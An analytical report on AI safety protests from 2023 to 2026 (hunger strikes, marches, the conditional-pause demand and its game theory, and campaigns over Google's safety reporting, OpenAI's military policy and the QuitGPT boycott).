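Prolonged fasting can kill or cause permanent damage. It can also impair the mind, so a striker may lose the ability to decide whether to continue. Eating again after a long fast can cause serious complications too. Johannes Wier Stichting (2014), a Dutch human rights organisation for health workers, describes hunger strikers in Turkey who developed Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome after doctors without the necessary knowledge force-fed them inadequately. The syndrome is a brain disorder that can permanently damage memory.

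The main ethical guidance for doctors is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017). Its central rule is that doctors must respect an informed and voluntary refusal of food, even when this will predictably lead to harm. It calls force-feeding a competent person "never ethically acceptable", which conflicts with the European Court's position. Doctors must check that the striker is mentally able to make the decision and understands the consequences. They should ask every day whether the striker wants to go on, and record what the striker wants done if he or she can no longer answer.

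The declaration also requires doctors to make sure nobody is pressuring the striker to continue. They should talk to strikers in private, because pressure can come from fellow strikers and family as well as from the authorities. Such pressure is a concern outside an office block, where a striker may have supporters, journalists and a public count of the days. Biggs notes that the shame of surrendering can help a striker withstand hunger, but it could also keep someone fasting who privately wanted to stop.

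The WMA wrote its rules mainly for prisons and detention centres, where somebody has a duty to provide a doctor. Strikers on the street have to arrange their own medical care. Michaël Trazzi, whose strike ended after he fainted, wrote during it that he was watching his health and that medics at nearby King's Cross were willing to help quickly in an emergency. He thought the strike was relatively safe given its length so far.

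Some people who shared the strikers' fears about AI thought even discussing the protests might be dangerous. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter reported the post to the moderators, arguing that attention would encourage others to harm themselves to get it too. Elsewhere, a critic wanted a firm rule against sacrificing one's life for a cause, fearing that suicidal people would use AI as a justification instead of getting help. Others replied that adults may take risks with their own lives that they may not take with other people's. That argument is weaker for a public protest, because it is partly an invitation to join in.

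### Mikhail Samin's objection and Michaël Trazzi's reply

The fullest criticism of the 2025 strikes came from Mikhail Samin, who also believes that AI is likely to kill everyone unless people stop it. He did not oppose hunger strikes in general. He had once risked imprisonment he regarded as unjust, and had considered when he might refuse food in prison. In online comments during the strikes, he said he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not started.

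Samin thought a hunger strike could be powerful if it had a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target that would either give in or look like a villain. He thought these strikes fell short because AI companies would not make large concessions to a handful of outsiders, and American media rarely give hunger strikes much coverage. Even wide coverage might not help, in his view. People needed to learn that scientists think AI could kill everyone, and why, but a hunger strike mostly shows that somebody is very frightened. Readers who did not already share the fear might decide that only strange people held it.

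His most hurtful charge was that the strikers were "vibe-protesting", meaning they had chosen an action because it felt right. He urged people to spend more than five minutes on their theory of change, or how an action is supposed to achieve its aim, before risking their lives. When others objected, he said the five-minute remark was advice to future protesters, but he maintained that neither Reichstadter nor Trazzi had thought the matter through. He had talked to Reichstadter before the strike and got the impression that Reichstadter was fasting because it seemed the right thing to do in an emergency.

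Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he had thought a lot about why the London strike would do more good than harm. He said he was not treating Demis Hassabis as a villain and was asking for a statement that he thought Hassabis could reasonably make. Business Insider had already published two articles, and Trazzi had given three interviews in the previous 24 hours. He also denied that he had acted out of powerlessness, and said it was empowering to say openly what he thought DeepMind should do.

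Trazzi's account of how the strike would work has a gap. A person who talked to him before he began recalled his theory as "If I do this, other people might". Sheremet did join, but recruiting more strikers helps only if they can influence the company. The same person argued that DeepMind could ignore Trazzi if he was not willing to die, and that if he was, DeepMind should still ignore him and his death would deprive the movement of someone useful.

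The dilemma is a good objection to a hunger strike as a threat, but a weaker one to a strike as a way of getting attention, and some of Trazzi's defenders valued his strike for that. One said the purpose was to get the public to take the idea of extinction from AI seriously. Samin answered that attention is a poor measure, since people also pay attention to cranks, and that activists should seek publicity that makes their arguments look sound. Another defender expected most early protests to fail, but thought they might prepare people to recognise a better moment for a hunger strike. A critic replied that activists could learn this from past movements without anyone starving.

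Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum also disagreed, without resolving the question. The one who reported the post thought the strike could not force Anthropic to do anything and would impress only people who already agreed with the strikers. Another, who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests, replied that he or she was very uncertain about hunger strikes because they differed from those protests, but that critics were far too quick to call them useless.

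Samin said he would partly change his mind if coverage of the strike spread widely in the United States with a good message. Trazzi suggested that they look back at the end of the year. On 8 January 2026 he released his documentary and, in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, offered it as his best follow-up to Samin. By then the strike had drawn some American coverage, but parts of the press had mocked the strikers or blurred their argument, so the result didn't clearly support either man. The film could hardly settle the question, because Trazzi was one of the strikers.

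### Whether Anthropic was the wrong target

Reichstadter's choice of company puzzled many observers, because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals. Shortly before starting his own fast, Trazzi gave several reasons it might still be a good choice. Stop AI had already got into trouble at OpenAI, where security would probably have removed a striker sooner. Many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a striker at the entrance would start arguments inside the company, and removing him would start more. Trazzi believed employees had helped shape Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, the year before. Amodei often spoke about the dangers of AI and would look inconsistent if he treated a striker badly. A meeting also seemed more likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

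Samin dismissed these points as obvious and surface-level, but they do identify a target that might feel shame, which is one of the things a hunger strike depends on. The same reputation also protects Anthropic from public pressure, because people who know it as the careful company are less ready to see it as a villain. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that it was not even the most famous of the companies neglecting safety. A strike there therefore depended heavily on the consciences of employees and executives. Amodei never gave Reichstadter the meeting that Trazzi had thought comparatively likely.

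### Whether one company could grant the demand

Anthropic could have stopped developing AI without anyone's permission, but that would have meant giving up its business, and one man's hunger strike was unlikely to persuade it to do so. Trazzi's demand for a conditional pause avoided this problem because DeepMind could make the promise and continue its work until its rivals agreed.

Samin thought this made the demand nearly worthless. He wrote that the other companies were "vanishingly unlikely" to all agree unless the American government told them to. In his view, the promise would inform people about DeepMind's position but not lead to a halt. He suggested asking DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

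A commenter who was otherwise sceptical of hunger strikes disagreed, and called the demand a very smart move because DeepMind had little reason to refuse it and agreement would, in the commenter's view, be a publicity victory for those who wanted a pause. Another suggested that if one chief executive responded, those who stayed silent would look worse. Samin doubted that a reply from Hassabis would affect Amodei's reputation much.

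Both sides have a point, because a hunger strike can win only a small concession, while slowing down AI would take a large one. Samin's alternative would have met both conditions better, since lobbying a government is also a small step for a company, and only governments could make every developer stop. Hassabis did not publicly make even the less demanding promise, so keeping the demand small was evidently not enough.

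### Whether a hunger strike is coercion

Gandhi, who fasted in protest 17 times by Waging Nonviolence's count, regarded the prison hunger strikes of the suffragettes and Irish republicans as coercive and close to blackmail, but saw his own fasts as appeals meant to persuade fellow Indians. Governments facing hunger strikes have often called them blackmail too. An Australian immigration minister defended force-feeding an asylum seeker by arguing that giving in to "emotional blackmail" would lead hundreds or thousands of others to refuse food.

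A company could make the same argument with some justification. If Anthropic changed its policy because a man was starving outside, someone with the opposite demand could start a hunger strike there the next day. Willingness to suffer does not show who is right about AI, and a decision that affects millions of people should not depend on it.

The strikers can answer that they threatened nobody else, left the doors open and let the company carry on working. A threat to starve can still be coercive if its purpose is to make refusing too hard, and Reichstadter's promise to continue until Amodei met him had that form. But coercion is not always wrong, and a prisoner with no other way to complain may have a good case for it. Reichstadter could speak, publish and demonstrate freely, so he could not make that case. He would say the emergency justified his strike, which again depends on whether he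 is right about AI.

Trazzi's strike looks more like Gandhi's kind of appeal. He addressed a man who had acknowledged the danger, asked for a promise consistent with that view, and did not say he would fast to the death. Samin objected to this approach, arguing that a hunger strike is designed to make its target look heartless and that anyone who does not want that should choose another tactic.

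## Marches and vigils, and the demand for a conditional pause

Marching is much less demanding than a hunger strike, so more people can join, and organisers can point to the crowd as evidence of support. A march puts little direct pressure on a company, whose staff can keep working while a few hundred people march outside, so much depends on what the marchers ask for. Since early 2026, protesters at the larger marches have mostly asked chief executives to promise a conditional pause, which would begin only if their rivals stopped too.

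### From Brussels to London

On 23 May 2023, five members of PauseAI stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels to protest against an AI event the company was holding. In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a report for Politico, Volpicelli (2023) describes a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable."

PauseAI (2023) said it picked Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But it addressed its main demand to governments, particularly the European Union, which it asked to organise a summit on the dangers of AI. Its press release argued that companies would not risk their competitive position by stopping voluntarily, so governments had to impose a pause. It added that a single government would hesitate too, because no country wants to stop first, and concluded that only an international solution would work. The conditional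 pause is a later answer to the same problem.

PauseAI's *About Us* calls Brussels the group's first public action. PauseAI's separate list of protests includes earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May, so "first" may mean the first that the group's founder organised himself.

Governments did hold an AI safety summit that November, at Bletchley Park in England, and PauseAI protested outside. Its crowds stayed small for some time. Dozens of people gathered at OpenAI in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported about a dozen at OpenAI that May, before another international meeting in Seoul.

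The London march of Saturday 28 February 2026 was far bigger. PauseAI and Pull the Plug led it from OpenAI's office through King's Cross, past Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. They had arranged the route with the police. PauseAI (2026) said that day that more than 300 people took part, and PauseAI UK later wrote "around 300". Transformer, which had a reporter there, also estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalls marching with "thousands", but no other count is close to that.

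For this march, PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", by which it meant supporting one if every other player paused at the same time and independent auditors monitored each company and country. PauseAI believed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed, and it was now seeking the same agreement from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Many of the marchers had other concerns, so the turnout does not show how many wanted a conditional pause. Outside Meta, the host asked whether people trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. One speaker, who had won a court case against Apple over its App Store, hardly mentioned AI.

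### The San Francisco marches of 2026

Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, held its first big march on Saturday 21 March 2026, from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI. Trazzi put attendance at nearly 200 and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, a local television report by Campbell (2026), mentions only "dozens" outside Anthropic. Both could be right if more people joined along the way. The marchers included Guido Reichstadter, who had fasted at Anthropic's building the previous September, former technology workers, and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. Futurism described the march as a call for a "complete stop" and didn't mention that the demand was conditional, an omission some reporters had also made during the hunger strikes.

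The next march, on 11 July, probably drew more than the 200 or so people from 13 groups that Trazzi expected. Financial Express reported about 400 without saying who counted them, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Hunter, who photographed the march for Mission Local, wrote "hundreds", and the writer Robin Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in the low hundreds. These reports are all consistent with a turnout of between 200 and 400.

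The marchers met at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, crossed the Fourth Street bridge and went on to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accompanied by a marching band. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had predicted that the participants would be "half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups". "Our conspiracy" was his joking name for people who share his worries about AI.

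The demand itself drew some people to march. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) explains that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came because this one had an objective that companies could conceivably meet. He also thought a pause would do good even if the worst fears were wrong, since businesses and researchers could spend decades learning to use the models that already exist.

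Stop the AI Race then began something closer to a vigil. Its members planned to stand outside Anthropic every day until the companies met their demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*. On one Monday in July, employees walked in and out past protesters with a large black flag bearing the group's name. One of the protesters, Hunter Glenn, had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer started using AI tools, though he said he worried more about the threat to civilisation. Unlike a hunger strike, a daily vigil can last for months because people can take turns, but its length also makes it easier for a company to get used to.

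The march on Thursday 17 September had a different target, the city government. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for government action on the pace of AI, and Trazzi complained that Washington had not responded. So he led people from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within San Francisco. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported only dozens of marchers, some of whom chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement.

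This demand is hard to reconcile with the one from July. A pause in San Francisco alone would stop OpenAI and Anthropic at home but let rivals elsewhere continue, which the conditional pause was meant to avoid. Trazzi's group also wanted a global treaty, so the emergency may have been mainly a way to get some government to act first.

### The October walkout and Anthropic's share listing

KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI on 20 October with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". They were a small part of a national walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses to press Congress for regulation. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March,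 the climate group Sunrise Movement, Stop the AI Race and Evitable. Groups that fear extinction were a minority in the coalition, whose members mostly work on other causes. The slogan, "Freeze AI Now", does not make a freeze conditional on what rivals do. American companies would not need that condition if Congress froze them all at once, but the freeze would not cover companies abroad.

The rally outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, returned to a narrower demand. Sydney von Arx of Ban RSI told the Guardian that AI systems should not create other AI systems, according to UA.News. About three dozen people from two groups had arrived by 11 o'clock, and KQED later reported more than 100. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, describes the protesters as AI researchers and community members. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former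 OpenAI researcher, was among the speakers and said autonomous AI development was something "a comic book supervillain mad scientist" would pursue. The rally was lawful, but later in the day members of Stop AI blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wanted the company to lobby governments and work with its competitors towards a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic had itself told investors that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision. The protesters agreed, but Ban RSI's demand also covers self-improvement with supervision, which Anthropic's statement does not rule out.

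On the same day, about 30 people protested at the Nasdaq exchange in New York, mainly over money. According to Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'*, they wanted a freeze on "reckless" AI development and no public bailout if the AI boom collapsed. The organisers said index funds would put workers' pensions into newly listed AI companies while early investors cashed out. They also said police had arrested several people there.

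### Why organisers address employees

Trazzi asked employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to join the September march, where protesters called on them to quit and push for international limits. The companies depend on these specialists, and organisers have some reason to expect them to listen, because some of the protesters have the same training and probably some of the same friends. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who marched in July, for example, belonged to a fellowship programme whose alumni go on to work at companies such as Anthropic.

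The employees' own petition is better evidence that many of them are sympathetic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July. They urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They also wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. An employee who believes that will probably ignore a demand that the company stop tomorrow, but might support a conditional promise to pause.

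Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that without public pressure no company could push back against its shareholders by itself, "no matter how good hearted they are". PauseAI quoted him in its call for an early protest at Google DeepMind. By this reasoning, a march helps people inside the companies who already want to slow down, because they can tell colleagues and investors that the public wants it too.

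Trazzi told the Los Angeles Times that the companies were not evil and that the race was the problem. This is a sensible message for employees, who are unlikely to listen to someone who calls them villains. The message was less clear in July, when he led chants with expletives against Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

The organisers also have difficulty drawing a large crowd when employees are at work. The marches of February, March and July were all on Saturdays, when more people are free to march but fewer employees are in the office. The September march reached the offices on a Thursday morning and drew only dozens of people. The daily presence at Anthropic probably exposed more employees to the demand than any of the large marches did.

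Asking employees to resign may also undermine efforts to have them persuade their company. If the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less inclined to press for a promise. A resignation can still attract attention, as Coxon's did, but each employee can resign only once. Many employees also have more immediate worries. More than 4,500 people at Google signed a petition that summer for guaranteed severance and other layoff protections, several times as many as had signed "Pacing the Frontier" across all the companies.

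### What the promise would bind a company to do

Stop the AI Race wants each chief executive to "publicly commit" to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". During the pause, people could keep using existing AI systems, but companies would stop training larger and more capable ones, and their researchers would move to narrower applications or safety work. The demand does not specify how long the pause would last.

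The word "commit" matters to the organisers. In a passage that Sloan quotes, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Trazzi objects that this is not a commitment. A company that said it expected to pause and then carried on would have made a wrong prediction, but it would not have broken a promise.

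PauseAI asks executives only to support a pause, which makes its demand weaker than Stop the AI Race's on this point. Its demand is stronger on verification because it names independent auditors, while Stop the AI Race uses only the word "credibly".

### Two companies that would both rather pause

Suppose only two companies, A and B, build frontier models, and each must decide whether to pause or race. The numbers below stand for everything a company cares about, including profit and the safety of its own staff, and higher is better.

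| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A knows that B will pause, A should pause too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If A knows that B will race, A should race, because it gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice. So there are two stable outcomes: both companies pause or both race. In either case, neither company can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies prefer the pause, but each will race if it fears the other will.

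That fear can be reasonable. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability *p*. Pausing gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is more than one half. If each company thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will pause, both will race, even though each would have preferred that both pause.

A conditional promise helps because a company that keeps it never ends up pausing alone. If B makes the same promise, both can pause and A gets 3. If B refuses, both race and A gets 1, as it would have anyway. With these numbers, an honest company loses nothing by promising and may gain a good deal. Trazzi probably had this in mind during his 2025 hunger strike, when he argued that global coordination would follow if enough leaders made the statement publicly (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and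 DeepMind offices*).

But promises alone do not start a pause. If A will stop once B stops, and B will stop once A stops, both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. Somebody has to propose a date for everyone to stop. A company that intends to race also has a reason to make the promise, since it gets 2 if its rival pauses and only 1 if its rival races. B therefore cannot be sure from A's promise alone that A is sincere.

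### When racing alone pays better

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 rather than 3 if B pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the term for the competition between AI companies.

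In the first example, a company that trusted its rival had no reason to cheat, but here trust makes cheating more attractive. A's best outcome is to promise a pause, then carry on in secret while B stops. B knows this, so it would be foolish to stop because of a promise it cannot check.

Verification makes a secret race less likely to succeed. Suppose both companies have paused and A considers starting again in secret. Let *q* be the chance that B finds out in time, in which case B also resumes and each gets 1. If B does not find out, A gets 4. Cheating gives A an average of 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, while keeping the promise gives it 3. Cheating is worse only if *q* is more than one third, so A does better on average by staying paused if the chance of discovery is one in two, but by cheating if it is one in four.

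The more a side could gain by racing alone, the more reliably inspectors need to catch cheating. If racing alone were worth 10, A would cheat unless the chance of discovery were more than about 78%. These sums also assume that B discovers the cheating before A gains anything from it, which would not be true if B learned of the secret project only when A had finished it.

Fortune (2026) reports that people in the companies want neutral guidance, with government support, that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control. Trazzi told Campbell in March that once everyone had agreed to a conditional pause, he thought "we can enforce" it. The order of agreement and enforcement matters more than he suggests, because companies have little reason to stop until they know that somebody can catch a company that cheats.

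People disagree about whether racing alone is worth 2 or 4 largely because they disagree about AI itself. One placard in July read "In a race off a cliff no one wins". Someone who believes that expects the winning company to gain little, because it will lose control of what it has built and suffer with everyone else. An executive who trusts the company's own safety work may expect a huge reward for winning. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, said on the day of Anthropic's listing that being a public company could increase the pressure to keep its competitive advantage. If so, the listing made racing alone more attractive and increased the need for inspectors. Convincing executives and employees that superintelligence would be dangerous has the opposite effect, so even marches that win no promise could make a later agreement easier.

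### One holdout, and the Chinese developers

There are several major labs, so a promise to pause if "every other major lab" does gives each of the others a veto. Suppose three companies build frontier models, and A and B promise to pause if all the others do. If C refuses, the condition fails and all three race. C can cause this without persuading anyone or breaking a promise.

March routes have included the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, so each company has four rivals in this group. If each rival had a 90% chance of pausing, independently of the rest, the chance that all four would pause would be about 66%. Adding three Chinese developers with the same chance would reduce it to about 48%. The companies' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because the last company to refuse would come under heavy pressure, and a company might promise more quickly once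 others had. Even so, requiring more companies to agree gives the agreement more ways to fail.

This condition protects an honest company, which never has to stop while a rival continues. It also shows campaigners which company to press next, because one that has not promised stands out. But a chief executive who does not want to pause can still promise to, counting on another company to refuse. A looser condition, such as a pause once the three leading companies agree, would be easier to meet, but those three would have to accept the risk that a fourth catches up.

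The word "major" creates a similar problem. If it covers only the current leaders, a smaller company can keep working and become a leader during the pause, but including everyone who might catch up makes the list very long. Axios notes that Chinese models with openly published weights, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. More developers would therefore have to join during a long pause.

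The most common objection to any slowdown also concerns China. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini's response to the employees' petition: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This is a strong argument against an American pause that doesn't depend on what China does. It is weaker against the conditional pause, under which American companies would keep going unless Chinese ones stopped too. Trazzi's announcement of the July march mentioned China by name.

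If Chinese developers must join, however, the American companies cannot bring about a pause even if they all agree. A Chinese company may not be free to promise one without its government's approval, and nobody at Anthropic can inspect a data centre in China. The Chinese government would have the same doubts about American companies, and might suspect that a freeze would preserve their lead. Governments would have to negotiate the agreement and the inspections, so meeting the demand on chief executives would require the international solution that PauseAI called for in Brussels in 2023.

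### Whether a promise that costs nothing changes anything

Mikhail Samin's objection to Trazzi's hunger strike, that a conditional promise to pause would not lead to a halt, also applies to the marches. A chief executive could make the promise, receive praise for it and still start a new training run. The promise might even do harm if it made a company look cautious and so reduced the demand for laws.

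Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was blunter about the industry leaders who had signed the petition. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. In the two-company example, a company that stopped alone would get 0 while its rival got 2 or more and kept building the dangerous system. His complaint is fairer if it is about the company's own contribution to the danger, because a company that stopped would at least stop adding to the race. Other critics suspect large companies of supporting safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. An agreement that froze development at the current level could suit whoever was ahead at the time.

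Defenders of the demand can accept that the promise is easy to make and argue that this is its purpose. In the first example, the companies race only because they doubt each other, and public statements could reduce that doubt. An executive who says the company would like to slow down but cannot because of its competitors also has no good reason to refuse a promise conditional on what those competitors do. If the executive still refuses, employees and the public learn that competition was not the only reason. If the executive agrees, employees have a specific statement to quote later.

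The strength of this reply depends on the payoff for racing alone. If it is below 3, public promises and a common date might be enough to start a pause, although nobody has tried. If it is above 3, as many executives seem to believe given the money invested in AI, the promise cannot hold companies to a pause, and its main value is in getting them to support inspections and a treaty. A company could show it meant the promise by accepting some of the burden before its rivals did. It could name the companies that have to join, define which training runs would stop, and let outside inspectors into its data centres while it was still racing.

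## Campaigns over a company's promises, customers and suppliers

A chief executive's promise to pause would be worth little if nobody checked whether the company kept it. In 2025 PauseAI tried to check a smaller promise, to report on safety tests. This was a campaign, which is narrower than a general protest against AI. A campaign targets one company over one grievance that outsiders can check, such as a missing document or a deleted rule, and tries to make ignoring the complaint more harmful to the company than dealing with it. The harm might be bad publicity, awkward questions from politicians or lost customers.

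These campaigns usually demand far less than the campaigners ultimately want. When PauseAI (2025) called people to Google DeepMind's London office, it asked only that Google keep its word, though it said its final goal was a moratorium on frontier AI.

### Google DeepMind's late safety report

Google and other companies signed an agreement to develop AI safely at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under commitment I, they would assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they would explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks. The commitments were voluntary. The promise of public transparency also excluded information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to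 a degree out of proportion to the benefit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a safety report. A Google product head said that the release was "experimental", that the company had run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card (a document that usually describes such tests) at the full launch. But as TIME points out, Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April, well before any protest, that the model card was missing. Google told the magazine it had tested the model before release, but did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had taken part.

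The model card came out 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document that gave detailed results and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of breaking the spirit of commitment I by reporting late, and of explicitly breaking commitment VIII by not saying whether governments were involved. Commitment I requires companies to test before deployment, but the passage PauseAI quotes sets no date for publishing the results, as some people who share PauseAI's fears pointed out online. The complaint about governments is stronger, because journalists had asked Google and it had declined to tell them.

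On 30 June PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office. The group had predicted that more than 100 people would come and later called the event its biggest yet, though London protests that summer generally drew a few dozen. PauseAI wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say for every release which governments and outside groups had tested the model and when.

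PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of parliament to ask them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis that repeated the three demands word for word. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, has 63 signatories, although press reports that day said 60. They came from the Westminster, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Google could ignore a few dozen protesters more easily than politicians who might one day vote on an AI law.

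Google denied any breach. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that the Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also named three of those testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but acknowledged that the Security Institute had received the model only after its release. This acknowledgment made the campaigners' case stronger than the letter had, because a government tester cannot influence the decision to release a model that is already public.

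Google partly met the demand to name its testers, but only for one model and five months late. Its statement included neither a timetable nor a new definition of deployment. A few months later it gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, and PauseAI's British organisers think their letter was at least part of the reason. The timing is consistent with that, but the press had been criticising Google since April and the institute had good reason to ask for earlier access itself, so nobody outside Google can say how much the letter contributed.

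### OpenAI's dropped ban on military use

PauseAI had run a narrow campaign before, with less success. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy without announcing the change, and a week later the press reported that it was taking on the Pentagon as a client. PauseAI (2024) and a group called No AGI, whose organiser Sam Kirchner later co-founded Stop AI, called a protest at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for 12 February. Dozens of people came and demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and accept no military clients.

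Anyone could check the grievance by comparing the old policy with the new one. But OpenAI had not clearly broken a promise, because a usage policy sets rules for customers and companies often revise such rules. The organisers' main argument was that if OpenAI would drop an ethical limit when it became inconvenient, nobody should trust its other limits. They also demanded that OpenAI stop trying to build AGI, a much larger request that it could have refused even if it gave up military work.

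OpenAI had already defended the change in January, saying that its rules still forbade using its tools to develop weapons or harm people and that some national-security work fitted its mission. The protest did not change that position. Two years later the company agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and many more people objected.

### The QuitGPT boycott

Dozens of left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties launched QuitGPT in late January 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting Donald Trump, and that US immigration authorities screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.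 The risk of AI causing human extinction was not among their main complaints.

QuitGPT aimed to hurt OpenAI where it seemed weak. It argued that ChatGPT was already losing market share, that OpenAI was losing far more money than it earned, and that many of ChatGPT's young and progressive users did not know about the alternatives. It also argued that making an example of OpenAI would warn other chief executives against helping Trump. The organisers took part of the idea from Scott Galloway, a marketing professor who had argued that cancelled subscriptions could unsettle the stock market and so pressure the president.

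The boycott grew quickly after 27 February. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). On 3 March demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters.

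QuitGPT's figures grew even faster. The organisers reported 17,000 website sign-ups around 12 February and claimed 700,000 pledges by the middle of the month. Their claim had reached 1.5 million by 2 March and passed 2.5 million that same week. Farrant (2026) explains that the 1.5 million included people who had shared a boycott message on social media or signed up on the website. Someone who posted about QuitGPT but kept using ChatGPT would therefore count, so the figures don't show how many customers left.

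*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that American uninstalls of the app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Futurism reported that uninstalls were up 413% in March and 132% in April compared with a year earlier. Part of that increase is due to growth, because an app with more users will have more people deleting it. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* cites Sensor Tower figures that put the growth in monthly users at 168% in January and 78% in April. If those are also yearly comparisons, the average user was only about 30% more likely to delete the app in April 2026 than in April 2025. In March, the average user was probably two to three times as likely to delete it as a year earlier. Many people therefore left after the Pentagon deal, but most of the effect had faded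 within two months.

Web traffic shows a similar pattern. Statcounter tracks which chatbots send visitors to other websites. It found that Claude's share of these visits rose from 0.92% in January to a weekly peak of 3.6% in March, then fell to 2.66% for April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). ChatGPT still had almost 77%, down from over 84% a year earlier.

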